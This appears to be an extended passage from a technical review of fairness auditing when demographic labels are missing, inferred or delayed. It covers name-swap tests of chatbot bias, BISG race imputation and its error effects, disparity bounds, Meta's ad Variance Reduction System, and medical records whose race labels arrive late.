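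Testers can also state the attribute outright, for example with a note that the user is a Black man. The model then doesn't have to infer the group from a name, and the tester can hold income or age fixed by stating them too. But few people introduce themselves this way, and an explicit mention of race may make a model more cautious. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) presented the same decisions with stated identities and with culturally typical names, and most models showed less net bias with names. They may treat people more equally when nobody mentions race, or they may not have inferred the group from the names.

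Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues: names, stated identities, earlier conversations by real users, and African American English. They put 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and topic, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers under at least one cue and less favourable answers under another, with both differences statistically significant. The same happened for gender in 8 of the 9 combinations. Testing with a single racial cue gave a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32% of the time.

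Some of these reversals probably have little to do with race. Earlier conversations also change the topic and length of the prompt, and dialect changes the wording of the request. The reading level of the prompt predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo-2, one of the three models, never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people really use, reporting the result for each one, and checking what else each cue changes.

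### Responses to a cue and outcomes for actual users

A name swap measures how a model responds when only the name changes. Among actual users, groups also differ on average in what they ask about and how they write, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect bias that arises from these differences.

Suppose a chatbot gives worse medical advice when someone writes in African American English. A name swap sends the same message under a Black name and a White name, so both get the same bad advice and the test measures no gap. Black users as a group would still get worse advice, because more of them write that way. A name swap can also overstate the gap between groups. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2024 study, notes that not everyone shares their name. At the time of the study, ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of chats, so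 even a large response to names would have affected a minority of them.

Real résumés can also contain demographic clues other than the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés even after identifying details were removed. Putting a new name on a résumé leaves those clues in place, so they may contradict the name.

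To measure outcomes for actual users, a tester would have to compare the answers that members of each group receive to their own requests. The tester would need group labels for real people or have to infer them from data such as names. Groups that ask different questions should sometimes get different answers, so the tester would also have to decide which differences in the requests justify a difference in the response.

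## Race inferred from surname and address in insurance, lending and advertising

American lenders and insurers usually know a customer's name and address but not the customer's race, partly because the law limits when they may ask. To check whether decisions differ by race, companies and regulators therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes the best-known case, in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in an investigation of car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Race inferred this way is a proxy label, and its errors affect every comparison between groups.

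### How BISG works

BISG starts from census tables of how many people with each surname belong to each race, then updates those shares using the person's address. For race r, surname s and area g, the estimate is

$$\Pr(\text{race } r)=\frac{p_r\,q_r}{\sum_{k} p_k\,q_k}$$

where p_r is the share of people called s who are of race r, q_r is the share of all people of race r who live in area g, and the sum runs over all races. Take a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and 60% White, and an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its White population. The probability that someone there with this surname is Black is

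$$\frac{0.4\times 0.0003}{0.4\times 0.0003+0.6\times 0.0001}=\frac{0.00012}{0.00018}\approx 0.67$$

The formula assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race, so that q_r is the same for every surname. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, say this is often implausible because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. If a large Black family with this surname lives in the area, the true probability that a resident with the surname is Black is higher than 0.67.

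Several variants of BISG are designed to improve the estimate. BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each race's term by the share of people of that race who have that first name. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) report in *STRATA* that this raised the correlation between estimated and reported race for Black applicants from 0.71 to 0.75 in a test on 279,000 mortgage applications. Their model, STRATA, replaces the formula with a neural network that processes names letter by letter and combines them with census data about the neighbourhood. On voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, BISG labelled 28.0% of non-White people as White, compared with 17.8% for STRATA. The researchers work for the company behind STRATA and trained it on other voters from the same three states. They have retracted an earlier comparison that put the BISG figure at 41.8%.

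BISG is hard to use outside the United States because few other countries publish tables of names by race. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the tables with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. A list alone can mislead. For example, the language model listed "Lee" as an Asian surname, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The method therefore clusters similar names and compares each cluster's geographic distribution with that of each racial group. On American voter files it was about as accurate as BISG, and it could also predict the religious sect of voters in Lebanon.

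### How wrong labels shrink or enlarge a gap

Imagine a lender that approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants. An auditor divides the applicants by proxy label. Of those labelled White, 90% are White and 10% Black. Of those labelled Black, 70% are Black and 30% White. If the mislabelled applicants fare like others of their own race, the auditor observes these approval rates:

$$0.9\times 80+0.1\times 60=78\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\times 60+0.3\times 80=66\%$$

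The observed gap is 12 points instead of 20. In general, if a share p of one labelled group and a share q of the other are labelled correctly, the observed gap is (p + q − 1) times the true gap. Here that is 0.6 × 20 = 12.

The errors can also make the measured gap larger than the true one if they depend on where people live. Say the lender serves two areas of equal size, East and West. East is 75% Black and 25% White, and West is the reverse. The lender approves 50% of applicants in East and 90% in West, regardless of race. It therefore approves 60% of Black applicants (0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90) and 80% of White applicants, a true gap of 20 points again. If the proxy relies so heavily on the address that it labels everyone in East Black and everyone in West White, the auditor measures a gap of 40 points.

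Three quarters of the labels in this second example are correct. If the errors had been unrelated to approval, they would have cut the measured gap to 10 points. Instead the gap doubled, because the Black applicants mislabelled as White lived in the area with more approvals and the White applicants mislabelled as Black lived in the area with fewer. An auditor therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a measured gap is too small or too large.

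### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured both effects using North Carolina's voter file, which lists each voter's name, address and self-reported race. They assigned each of the 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes (postal areas) the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. All the premiums are quotes for drivers with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so racial differences in premiums can come only from place, age and sex.

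They then labelled each voter with the most likely race according to BIFSG. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but the errors were uneven. BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters as White (nearly a third of all Black voters) and 82,036 White voters as Black (less than 7% of all White voters).

Auditors often put race into a regression, which here amounts to comparing each group's average premium with that of White drivers. With proxy labels, the average for the group labelled j becomes a mixture:

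$$\tilde\beta_j=\frac{1}{\tilde n_j}\sum_k n_{k\to j}\,\beta_k$$

where β_k is the true average for race k, n_{k→j} is the number of people of race k labelled j, and ñ_j is the total number labelled j. To isolate this mixing, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and compared the results across the proxy labels. The table shows how much more each group pays per month than White drivers, in dollars.

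| Group | Reported race | Proxy labels, mixing only | Proxy labels, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The error counts explain the middle column. Measured from the true White average, the mixed average is $2.08 for drivers labelled Black and $0.37 for drivers labelled White, a gap of $1.71. Xin and colleagues prove that mixing must reduce the variation between groups when the errors in each direction balance. The errors between Black and White voters were unbalanced, with 140,072 in one direction and 82,036 in the other, although Xin and colleagues describe them as roughly balanced. Mixing still shrank all four gaps.

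With the actual premiums, proxy labels overstated the gap for Black drivers by 29%. The overstatement stayed at about 30% after the researchers controlled for age and sex (a gap of $3.26 with proxy labels against an actual $2.55) and then also for each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27 against $1.74). In the uncontrolled comparison, an insurer using the same method on the same data would have understated the gap for Hispanic drivers.

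The errors followed the pattern of East and West. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number implied by the statewide share, the proxy's error shifted by about 22 people towards labelling more residents Black. (The paper defines the error with the opposite sign, but the regression's intercepts fit only this reading.) ZIP codes with more Black voters also had higher premiums than their residents' race alone would predict. However, the dataset makes this effect more likely because its premiums vary only by place, age and sex. Errors tied to place might matter less in an insurer's own records, where premiums also depend on the driver.

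### Hard labels and probabilities

BISG produces a probability, and converting it into a single label discards information. Chasalow and colleagues show how much this can distort a gap within one area, even if the probabilities are perfect. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of wrong labels in the two labelled groups,

$$\text{observed gap}-\text{true gap}=-\,(m_1+m_2)\times\text{true gap}$$

This agrees with the first example above, where a 20-point gap loses 0.3 + 0.1 of its size, or 8 points. The result assumes that within an area, people of the same race have the same chance of approval whatever their name. In North Carolina the gap grew because the comparison covered many areas with different premiums, so those findings don't contradict this result.

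Chasalow and colleagues also compared hard labels with probabilities for estimating the racial make-up of the electorate in Florida's voter file. Counting each voter as their most likely race overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Adding up the probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

Probabilities are better for counting people, but using them to measure a gap takes more care. For example, an area might have 1,000 applicants, half of them Black, and two surnames shared by 500 applicants each. Applicants with surname A are 80% Black, and those with surname B are 20% Black. The lender again approves 60% of Black and 80% of White applicants, so it approves 64% of applicants with surname A and 76% of those with surname B. The auditor sees only these two rates and the surname probabilities.

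| Method | Black approval, % | White approval, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported race | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Most likely race | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Weighting by probability | 66.4 | 73.6 | 7.2 |
| Solving for the two rates | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Weighting counts each applicant called A as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one. This gives an even smaller gap than hard labels do, because it credits Black and White people with the same surname with the same approval rate. The last row instead treats the rates for each race, b and w, as unknowns:

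$$0.8b+0.2w=64,\qquad 0.2b+0.8w=76$$

The solution is b = 60 and w = 80. BIRDiE, a method Chasalow and colleagues recommend for this step, relies on the same assumption, that among people in the same area, a name affects the outcome only through race. They think this is often more plausible than the assumption behind weighting, that race makes no difference among people with the same name and area. Both assumptions can fail. The first fails, for example, if a lender treats people of the same race differently because of their surnames.

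### Bounds on the disparity

The approval rates of 64% and 76% don't determine which assumption is right. A lender that looked only at surnames would produce the same two rates, and the true gap would then be 7.2 points. As with the coloured digits, more data wouldn't help. Kallus and colleagues prove that more than one value of the gap fits the data unless the proxy perfectly predicts either race or the decision.

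They therefore calculate the whole range of gaps that the data allow. If P(A) is the share of Black people in an area and P(Ŷ) the share of applicants approved, the share who are both Black and approved must satisfy

$$\max\{0,\;P(A)+P(\hat Y)-1\}\;\le\;P(A,\hat Y)\;\le\;\min\{P(A),\;P(\hat Y)\}$$

In the area with 1,000 applicants, 500 are Black and the lender approves 700. At most 500 of the approvals can go to White applicants, so at least 200 must go to Black applicants. At the other extreme, the lender approves all 500 Black applicants. Black approval therefore lies between 200/500 and 500/500, or 40% and 100%. Repeating the calculation for each surname and adding up the results narrows the range:

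| What the auditor knows | Black approval, % | White minus Black, points |
|---|---|---|
| Area only | 40 to 100 | −60 to 60 |
| Area and surname | 44 to 84 | −28 to 52 |

Even with surnames, the auditor can't tell which group the lender favours. Kallus and colleagues had the same problem with 14,903 real mortgage applications. The public data contain no surnames, so they used county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range they estimated for the gap contained the true value, but all were wide, and the researchers could not rule out a gap of zero.

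The ranges were more useful in a medical example with stronger proxies. The example was a formula that recommends high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and some of the genetic markers it uses are closely related to race. With these markers as the proxy, the range excluded zero and showed that the formula was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others. Wide ranges are still preferable to a single number that depends on an unchecked assumption, although they give a regulator little to act on.

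### Adding a small sample with reported race

An auditor who knows the true race of even a small part of the population can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine such a sample with BISG probabilities for everyone else. They calculate the gap both by weighting with the probabilities (D_P) and by fitting a straight line of decisions against probabilities (D_L). In the example with two surnames, fitting the line gives the same answer as solving the equations.

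Let f be 1 if the lender refuses an applicant, B be 1 if the applicant is Black, and b be the estimated probability of that. With accurate probabilities and enough data, the two calculations differ from the true gap D as follows:

$$D_P=D-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(f,B\mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)},\qquad D_L=D+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(f,b\mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

The first covariance is positive if the lender refuses Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same BISG probability. The second is positive if, among applicants of the same race, the lender more often refuses those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black. When both are positive, the true gap lies between D_P and D_L (7.2 and 20 points in the example). When both are negative, it still lies between them, but D_P is the larger. If the covariances have opposite signs, the true gap does not lie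 between D_P and D_L. Checking the signs requires the small sample, because both covariances involve actual race.

Elzayn and colleagues tested this on models that predicted whether people would vote, using voter files from six southern states. In each state, they took 150,000 voters and used the reported race of only 1,500. Their ranges were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. The earlier method's ranges consistently ran from −50 to 50 points, while the new ones almost always showed which group had the higher rate. Both methods' ranges always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error.

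They also used the bounds in training, to limit the size of a model's gap. In 12 tests on Florida data, with different measures and limits, their models always stayed within the limit on new data. Three other methods, including training on only the 1,500 labelled voters, stayed within it just once in total. Their models sometimes lost more accuracy than the others, but they also reduced the gap further.

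The 1,500 voters were a random sample, but in practice the people whose race is known may not be. In two examples from Elzayn and colleagues, Meta worked with the survey company YouGov to ask users for their race, and researchers studying American tax audits matched some taxpayers to voter records. The covariances could have different signs among people who don't answer surveys or register to vote.

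### Weak proxies and proxy groups

An accurate proxy reveals people's race, which they may not want a company to know. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, propose using deliberately inaccurate proxies and correcting for their errors. They prove that three suitable proxies are enough to measure a gap between groups accurately. In a test on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the proxies' accuracy could be as low as 68.85%.

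Three proxies can be enough to estimate the gap between two groups without any true labels. If each proxy is right with probability a in both groups and their errors are independent, the probability that two of them agree is a² + (1 − a)², the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. If every pair agrees 58% of the time, each proxy must be right 70% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. When the proxies differ in accuracy, the three pairwise agreement rates still give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. With two groups of equal size and labels that are 70% correct, the observed gap is 0.4 times the true one, so an auditor who observes a gap of 8 points can infer a true gap of 20.

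Proxies with independent errors are hard to find. Three variants of BISG, for example, would all use surname and address, so they would often be wrong about the same people. Their agreement would make them look more accurate than they are, and the auditor would correct too little.

Another approach gives up on estimating the gap and guarantees only that a model's errors stay below some limit. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, apply it to models that predict a probability f(X) for an outcome Y that is 0 or 1. Write g = 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Multiaccuracy requires the following quantity to be small for every group:

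$$\mathrm{AE}(f,g)=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g\,(f(X)-Y)\,]\,\bigr|$$

Multicalibration is stricter and also requires the predictions to be right at each level, so that among members of a group who receive a prediction of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. If a proxy ĝ puts a share e of people on the wrong side of the group's boundary, then

$$\mathrm{AE}(f,g)\le \mathrm{AE}(f,\hat g)+\min\Bigl(e,\;\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(f)\cdot e}\Bigr)$$

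where MSE is the model's mean squared error. The same extra term works for multicalibration. No single prediction can be off by more than 1, so misplacing a share e of people can change the average by at most e. The square root gives a tighter limit when the model is accurate. With e = 0.09, the extra term is 0.09 for a model with an MSE of 0.16 but only 0.06 for one with an MSE of 0.04.

Bharti and colleagues tested this on Californian census data, with a model that had no access to race and predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The bound guaranteed a multicalibration error of at most about 0.21 for every group. After they adjusted the predictions to be calibrated on the proxy groups, the guaranteed maximum fell to about 0.13. The adjustment doesn't require knowing anyone's true race, but someone has to measure e on people of known race from the same population.

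The guarantee is weaker for small groups because the error is averaged over the whole population, not over the group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, its error can't exceed 0.05 even if every prediction is completely wrong, so a limit of 0.13 doesn't protect it. Dividing each group's own bound by its share of the population would show how far its predictions could be off.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

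In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case alleging that its advertising system discriminated in who saw housing ads. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the VRS works.

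The eligible audience of an ad consists of the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. For each group g, E_g is the group's share of all ad impressions (showings of an ad) that this audience received in that time, and D_g is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance is

$$V=\tfrac12\sum_g\lvert E_g-D_g\rvert$$

Variance here means roughly the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match, which is different from the usual statistical variance. For race, Meta uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, White and other. If their eligible shares are 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and an ad's impressions divide 12%, 18%, 60% and 10%, the variance is ½(8 + 2 + 10 + 0) = 10%.

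While an ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids in the auctions that decide which ad a user sees. Users state their own gender, but Meta estimates race with BISG, assigning people to their most likely group at a threshold of 50%. Someone with a 0.67 probability of being Black therefore counts as fully Black. The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit:

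| Impressions of the ad | Gender, 10% limit | Gender, 5% limit | Estimated race, 10% limit | Estimated race, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Errors in the race labels can make an ad look more balanced than it is. If the eligible audience is half Black and half White, and an ad's impressions go 35% to Black users and 65% to White users, the true variance is 15%. If Meta labels 80% of each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to who sees the ad, it will count 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 65 = 41% of the impressions as going to Black users. The measured variance is then 9%, and the ad passes the 10% limit. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, finds the same problem in outside audits that compare how a platform delivers two ads.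 These audits missed real differences, especially small ones, when they ignored errors in inferred race. The paper proposes a correction based on the known error rates, which works even though the platform reports only totals.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance as an outside reviewer. Every four months, Meta sends it the eligible and actual impressions by group for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, along with Meta's own variance figures. Guidehouse recalculates the variances and the share of ads within each limit. This can reveal arithmetic mistakes, but Guidehouse can't check the impression counts or the race labels because it has no access to the underlying data. Meta also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy and hasn't disclosed how much, so a discrepancy could be due to the noise. Guidehouse acknowledged that the BISG threshold could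 affect the results but accepted 50% as standard practice.

### What Meta's metric misses

Even with correct labels, the metric can mislead because it counts impressions instead of people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and 100 men each see an ad once while one woman sees it 100 times, the ad's gender variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached.

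The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many people see it. Since 81% of the larger ads must meet the 10% limit for race, 19% may exceed it. To estimate what share of impressions those ads could account for, Imana and colleagues used political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and reach. In a sample with 1.3 billion impressions, the largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads are similarly concentrated, Meta could meet the target even when most impressions come from ads that exceed the limit. There is no evidence that it does this, and the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

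To test VRS, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf equipment, insurance and university courses. They declared one ad in each pair a housing ad, which switches VRS on. To measure race without BISG, they built audiences from North Carolina's voter file, taking Black voters from some media regions and White voters from others. Meta's reports of where people saw an ad therefore revealed their race.

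Without VRS, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers couldn't see the racial makeup of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. This method helps make those ads look balanced, but the resulting estimate of 42% Black users is close to the 43% they found by checking how many of the voters Meta had matched to accounts. VRS therefore seems to reduce variance by self-reported race too, even though Meta steers it with BISG labels.

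However, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six pairs of ads for a hair product, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. The variance can fall without anyone gaining access to an opportunity, because the formula contains only shares. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget instead of using VRS, and this reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

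Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, but it has not had to meet the same targets for those ads. Black users made up 43% to 44% of the hair-product ad's audience when the researchers declared it as a housing ad, 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% without VRS.

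## Audits whose group labels are missing, late or held elsewhere

Some auditors have real group labels and don't need to infer race from names and addresses. But they may know the race or sex of only some people, or learn it months after the decisions. Sometimes another organisation holds the labels.

### Hiding labels in a census audit

Many audits end in a recommendation: the auditor tries several ways of reducing bias, measures the results and picks one. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how often missing labels change that choice. The data came from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Models had to predict whether people had a high income, had a job, had public health insurance or had recently moved house. The audit compared five methods:

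- ordinary training;
- feature mixing, which adds artificial records made by blending real ones from different states or years;
- reweighing, which weights the training examples so that group and class label are no longer correlated;
- group mixing, which blends records using race and sex groups instead of states and years;
- threshold optimisation, which gives each group its own cutoff to equalise true-positive and false-positive rates.

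The last three need group labels. In some scenarios, Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels at random. In others, people in one majority group were four times as likely as everyone else to keep their labels, so minorities lost most of the labels. Each audit then used one of four rules to pick a method, such as choosing the one with the smallest demographic parity gap.

Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons with the fully labelled audit. But when Tomar reran the fully labelled audit with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a run), the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time. Many changes were between methods that scored almost the same. The 37.3% falls to 18.1% if we count only cases where each audit's recommended method led by at least one percentage point.

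The two rates are not fully comparable because a new seed also draws a different sample of people, while the audits with hidden labels used the same people as the original. Tomar acknowledges that rerunning the audit on a fixed sample would give a lower baseline, which some hidden-label scenarios might exceed.

The overall rates also hide a large difference between the four rules. The table shows how often the recommendation changed, in per cent.

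| Rule for choosing a method | Rerun with all labels | 90% hidden at random | All hidden | All hidden, identical models counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap, with a limit on lost accuracy | 66.7 | 47.3 | 58.9 | 29.8 |
| Demographic parity gap | 33.6 | 37.0 | 75.2 | 64.3 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 66.1 | 40.9 | 46.2 | 30.5 |
| Equalized odds gap, race and sex combined | 49.0 | 43.6 | 60.4 | 50.2 |
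| All four rules | 53.8 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 43.7 |

Tomar concludes that no scenario exceeds the baseline when identical models are counted as one. This is true for the four rules together but not for demographic parity, where hiding every label changed the recommendation about twice as often as a rerun did.

The last column corrects for a side effect of hiding every label. Without labels, reweighing gives everyone the same weight and group mixing has no groups to work with, so both produce the same model as ordinary training. An alphabetical tie-break then picks ordinary training, which Tomar treats as a change of name only. The correction seems too generous, because losing the labels did change the model if the labelled audit had recommended reweighing. A model reweighed with those labels would have made different predictions from an ordinarily trained one.

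The study's main limitation is that Tomar hid labels only from the five methods. The true labels were still used to measure the gaps and choose a method, so the study doesn't show that an auditor can score models without them. A typical group defined by race and sex had about 160 people in the test data. If a model is correct for 80% of them, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. With a tenth of the labels, an auditor would have about 16 people per group and a standard error of 10 points. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a similar shortage of labels in a company's audit of software that helps decide whether an insurer will cover a treatment. The results for sex and age were fairly precise, but those for race were less conclusive because too few records included race.

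### When a smaller gap means a worse model

An audit that reports race and sex separately can miss harm to a combined group, such as Black women. Tomar examined 31,154 cases where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex. In 69.9% of them, the gap between combined groups widened or accuracy fell for the worst-off combined group. The same test gave 55.0% for pairs of ordinarily trained models that differed only in their random seed, so much of the 69.9% is noise.

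Threshold optimisation had the highest rate, at 94.2%. Tomar writes that the other methods stay below the baseline, which is true of their combined rate (46.9%) but not of group mixing alone (65.4%).

Threshold optimisation lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst-off combined group, so the 94.2% is not evidence that the method shifts harm onto one group. Part of this loss arises because the method maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, while the other methods maximise plain accuracy. But balanced accuracy also fell, by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-off group. The equalized odds gap between combined groups shrank by 8.7 points.

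*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the others. Its example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose the system detects 80% of future cancers in White patients and 60% in Black patients (the figures are invented). Its developers raise the figure for Black patients to 70% by flagging more of the uncertain cases, but going further would cause too many false alarms. They could close the remaining gap by flagging fewer White patients, until the system detects only 70% of their cancers as well. This would not help any Black patient, but a report that gave only the gap would show an improvement from 10 points to zero.

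Levelling down is common because a gap measure requires equal rates but sets no level for them. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such predictions. Raising the lower group's rate a little and reducing the other's therefore loses less accuracy than raising the lower rate all the way to match the higher one. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead, such as detecting at least 75% of cancers. They also criticise reporting only the difference between groups, which hides whether anyone's results got worse.

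Limiting how much accuracy a model can lose also prevents most levelling down. Only 1.7% of the gains from threshold optimisation came from models whose accuracy was within one point of that from ordinary training. In those cases, the rate of harm to combined groups was 61.7%, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from the 55.0% baseline.

### Rerun baselines and what to report

How much results vary between runs depends on the system, so an auditor has to measure this variation for each one. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in their training seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, results varied 2.7 times as widely as would be expected from a single run's confidence interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) repeated a bias correction with 20 seeds, and every result for gender and residency stayed the same. The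 correction always targeted the smallest group, and the seed couldn't change which group that was.

Even a single trained model can give different results depending on how a computer runs it. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the model and the records fixed and changed the numerical precision of the calculations. With identical stored weights, some individual decisions changed, but no audit verdict did in the planned tests. Some verdicts did change with the lower-precision formats common in deployment. With 8-bit numbers, a language model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its demographic parity gap by sex fell from 0.057 to 0.042, so it passed the limit of 0.05. It failed again when adjusted to select as many people as the original. Every verdict that changed was close enough to the limit for sampling error to matter.

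Tomar proposes that every audit report include nine items:

| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | All the candidate methods; the rule for choosing one; which candidates made identical predictions |
| How much could be noise or missing data? | How often fully labelled reruns change the result; how many labels were available; whether some groups lost more labels than others |
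| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combined groups; worst-group accuracy beside overall accuracy; which group is worst off, and how often that changes between runs |

Some of these are already compulsory in New York City, where published audits of hiring software must cover combinations of sex and race and state how many people are in unknown categories. Tomar writes that no item requires demographic data that an institution doesn't already hold. But the rerun baseline requires all the labels, so an auditor with incomplete labels can't calculate it. They could rerun the audit with the labels they have, but this would measure something slightly different.

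### Medical records in which race arrives late

Labels can also arrive after an auditor needs them. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied records from more than 1,000 American primary-care practices. The database keeps dated versions of each record, so they could reconstruct what an auditor would have known at any time. Among 5.3 million adults whose race eventually appeared in the database, it arrived late for 73%, and at least 60 days late for more than half. These delays include any delay in asking patients and the time practices took to pass on their data.

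For their main test, Gosciak and colleagues took 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. When the quarter ended, the database listed race for 59% of them. The researchers calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, first with only the patients whose race was listed by then, and again with everyone once all the labels had arrived. The health data stayed the same, so any difference came from the late labels.

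The early rates were mostly too low, because patients with late labels were older, less healthy and saw doctors more often. For example, 28% of patients with late labels had a record of an HbA1c test, a blood test for diabetes, compared with 18% of the other patients. In the table below, the first two columns give the average size of the error in percentage points. The other columns show, in per cent, how often the early data overstated, understated or reversed the gap between two racial groups.

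| Outcome | Error in rates | Error in gaps | Gap overstated | Gap understated | Gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 | 51.6 | 41.2 | 7.2 |
| Hypertension | 1.49 | 1.05 | 29.4 | 64.6 | 6.0 |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 | 21.2 | 73.8 | 5.0 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 | 56.4 | 32.8 | 10.8 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 14.0 |
| HbA1c test | 4.78 | 1.34 | 43.4 | 42.8 | 13.8 |

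The errors in the gaps between groups are smaller than the errors in the rates because errors in the same direction partly cancel out. The early rate of HbA1c tests was 5.26 points too low for Black patients and 5.34 points too low for White patients, so the gap between them was off by only 0.08 points. For electrocardiograms, the early rate was 4.85 points too low for White patients but only 1.07 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so that gap was off by 3.78 points. Because the direction of the error in the gap varies, an auditor can't correct every early gap by adjusting it upwards or downwards.

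Results for smaller areas were less reliable. At individual practices, 13.39% of the rates were wrong by more than 10 points. In Arkansas, the gap in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients was almost zero in the early data but more than 5 points in the later data.

These errors may be larger than usual, because Gosciak and colleagues chose the first quarter of 2018 partly for its long delays. A year later, late labels made little difference. Gosciak and colleagues also left out about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded or was entered in a form their software couldn't interpret, so the error from those patients is unknown.

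### Why imputing race did not fix the gaps

Gosciak and colleagues then tried to fill in the missing labels with BIFSG, a version of BISG that also uses first names, weighting patients by the estimated probabilities. This brought the average rates closer to their final values for all six outcomes, but it significantly improved the estimated gaps between groups only for diabetes, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests.

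The early rates had mostly been too low for every group. With imputation, the rates were often too high for minority groups but never for White patients, so the errors no longer cancelled out when groups were compared. In an invented example, the true rates in two groups are 30% and 24%. If the early data give 25% and 19%, both rates are 5 points too low, but the gap of 6 points is correct. If imputation gives 29% and 26%, both rates are more accurate, but the gap shrinks to 3 points.

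Gosciak and colleagues recommend finding out why labels arrive late, collecting them faster and repeating earlier assessments as more labels come in. They warn that healthcare providers could otherwise get more favorable audit results because of the delays, whether or not they intend to.

### Decisions and demographics in separate datasets

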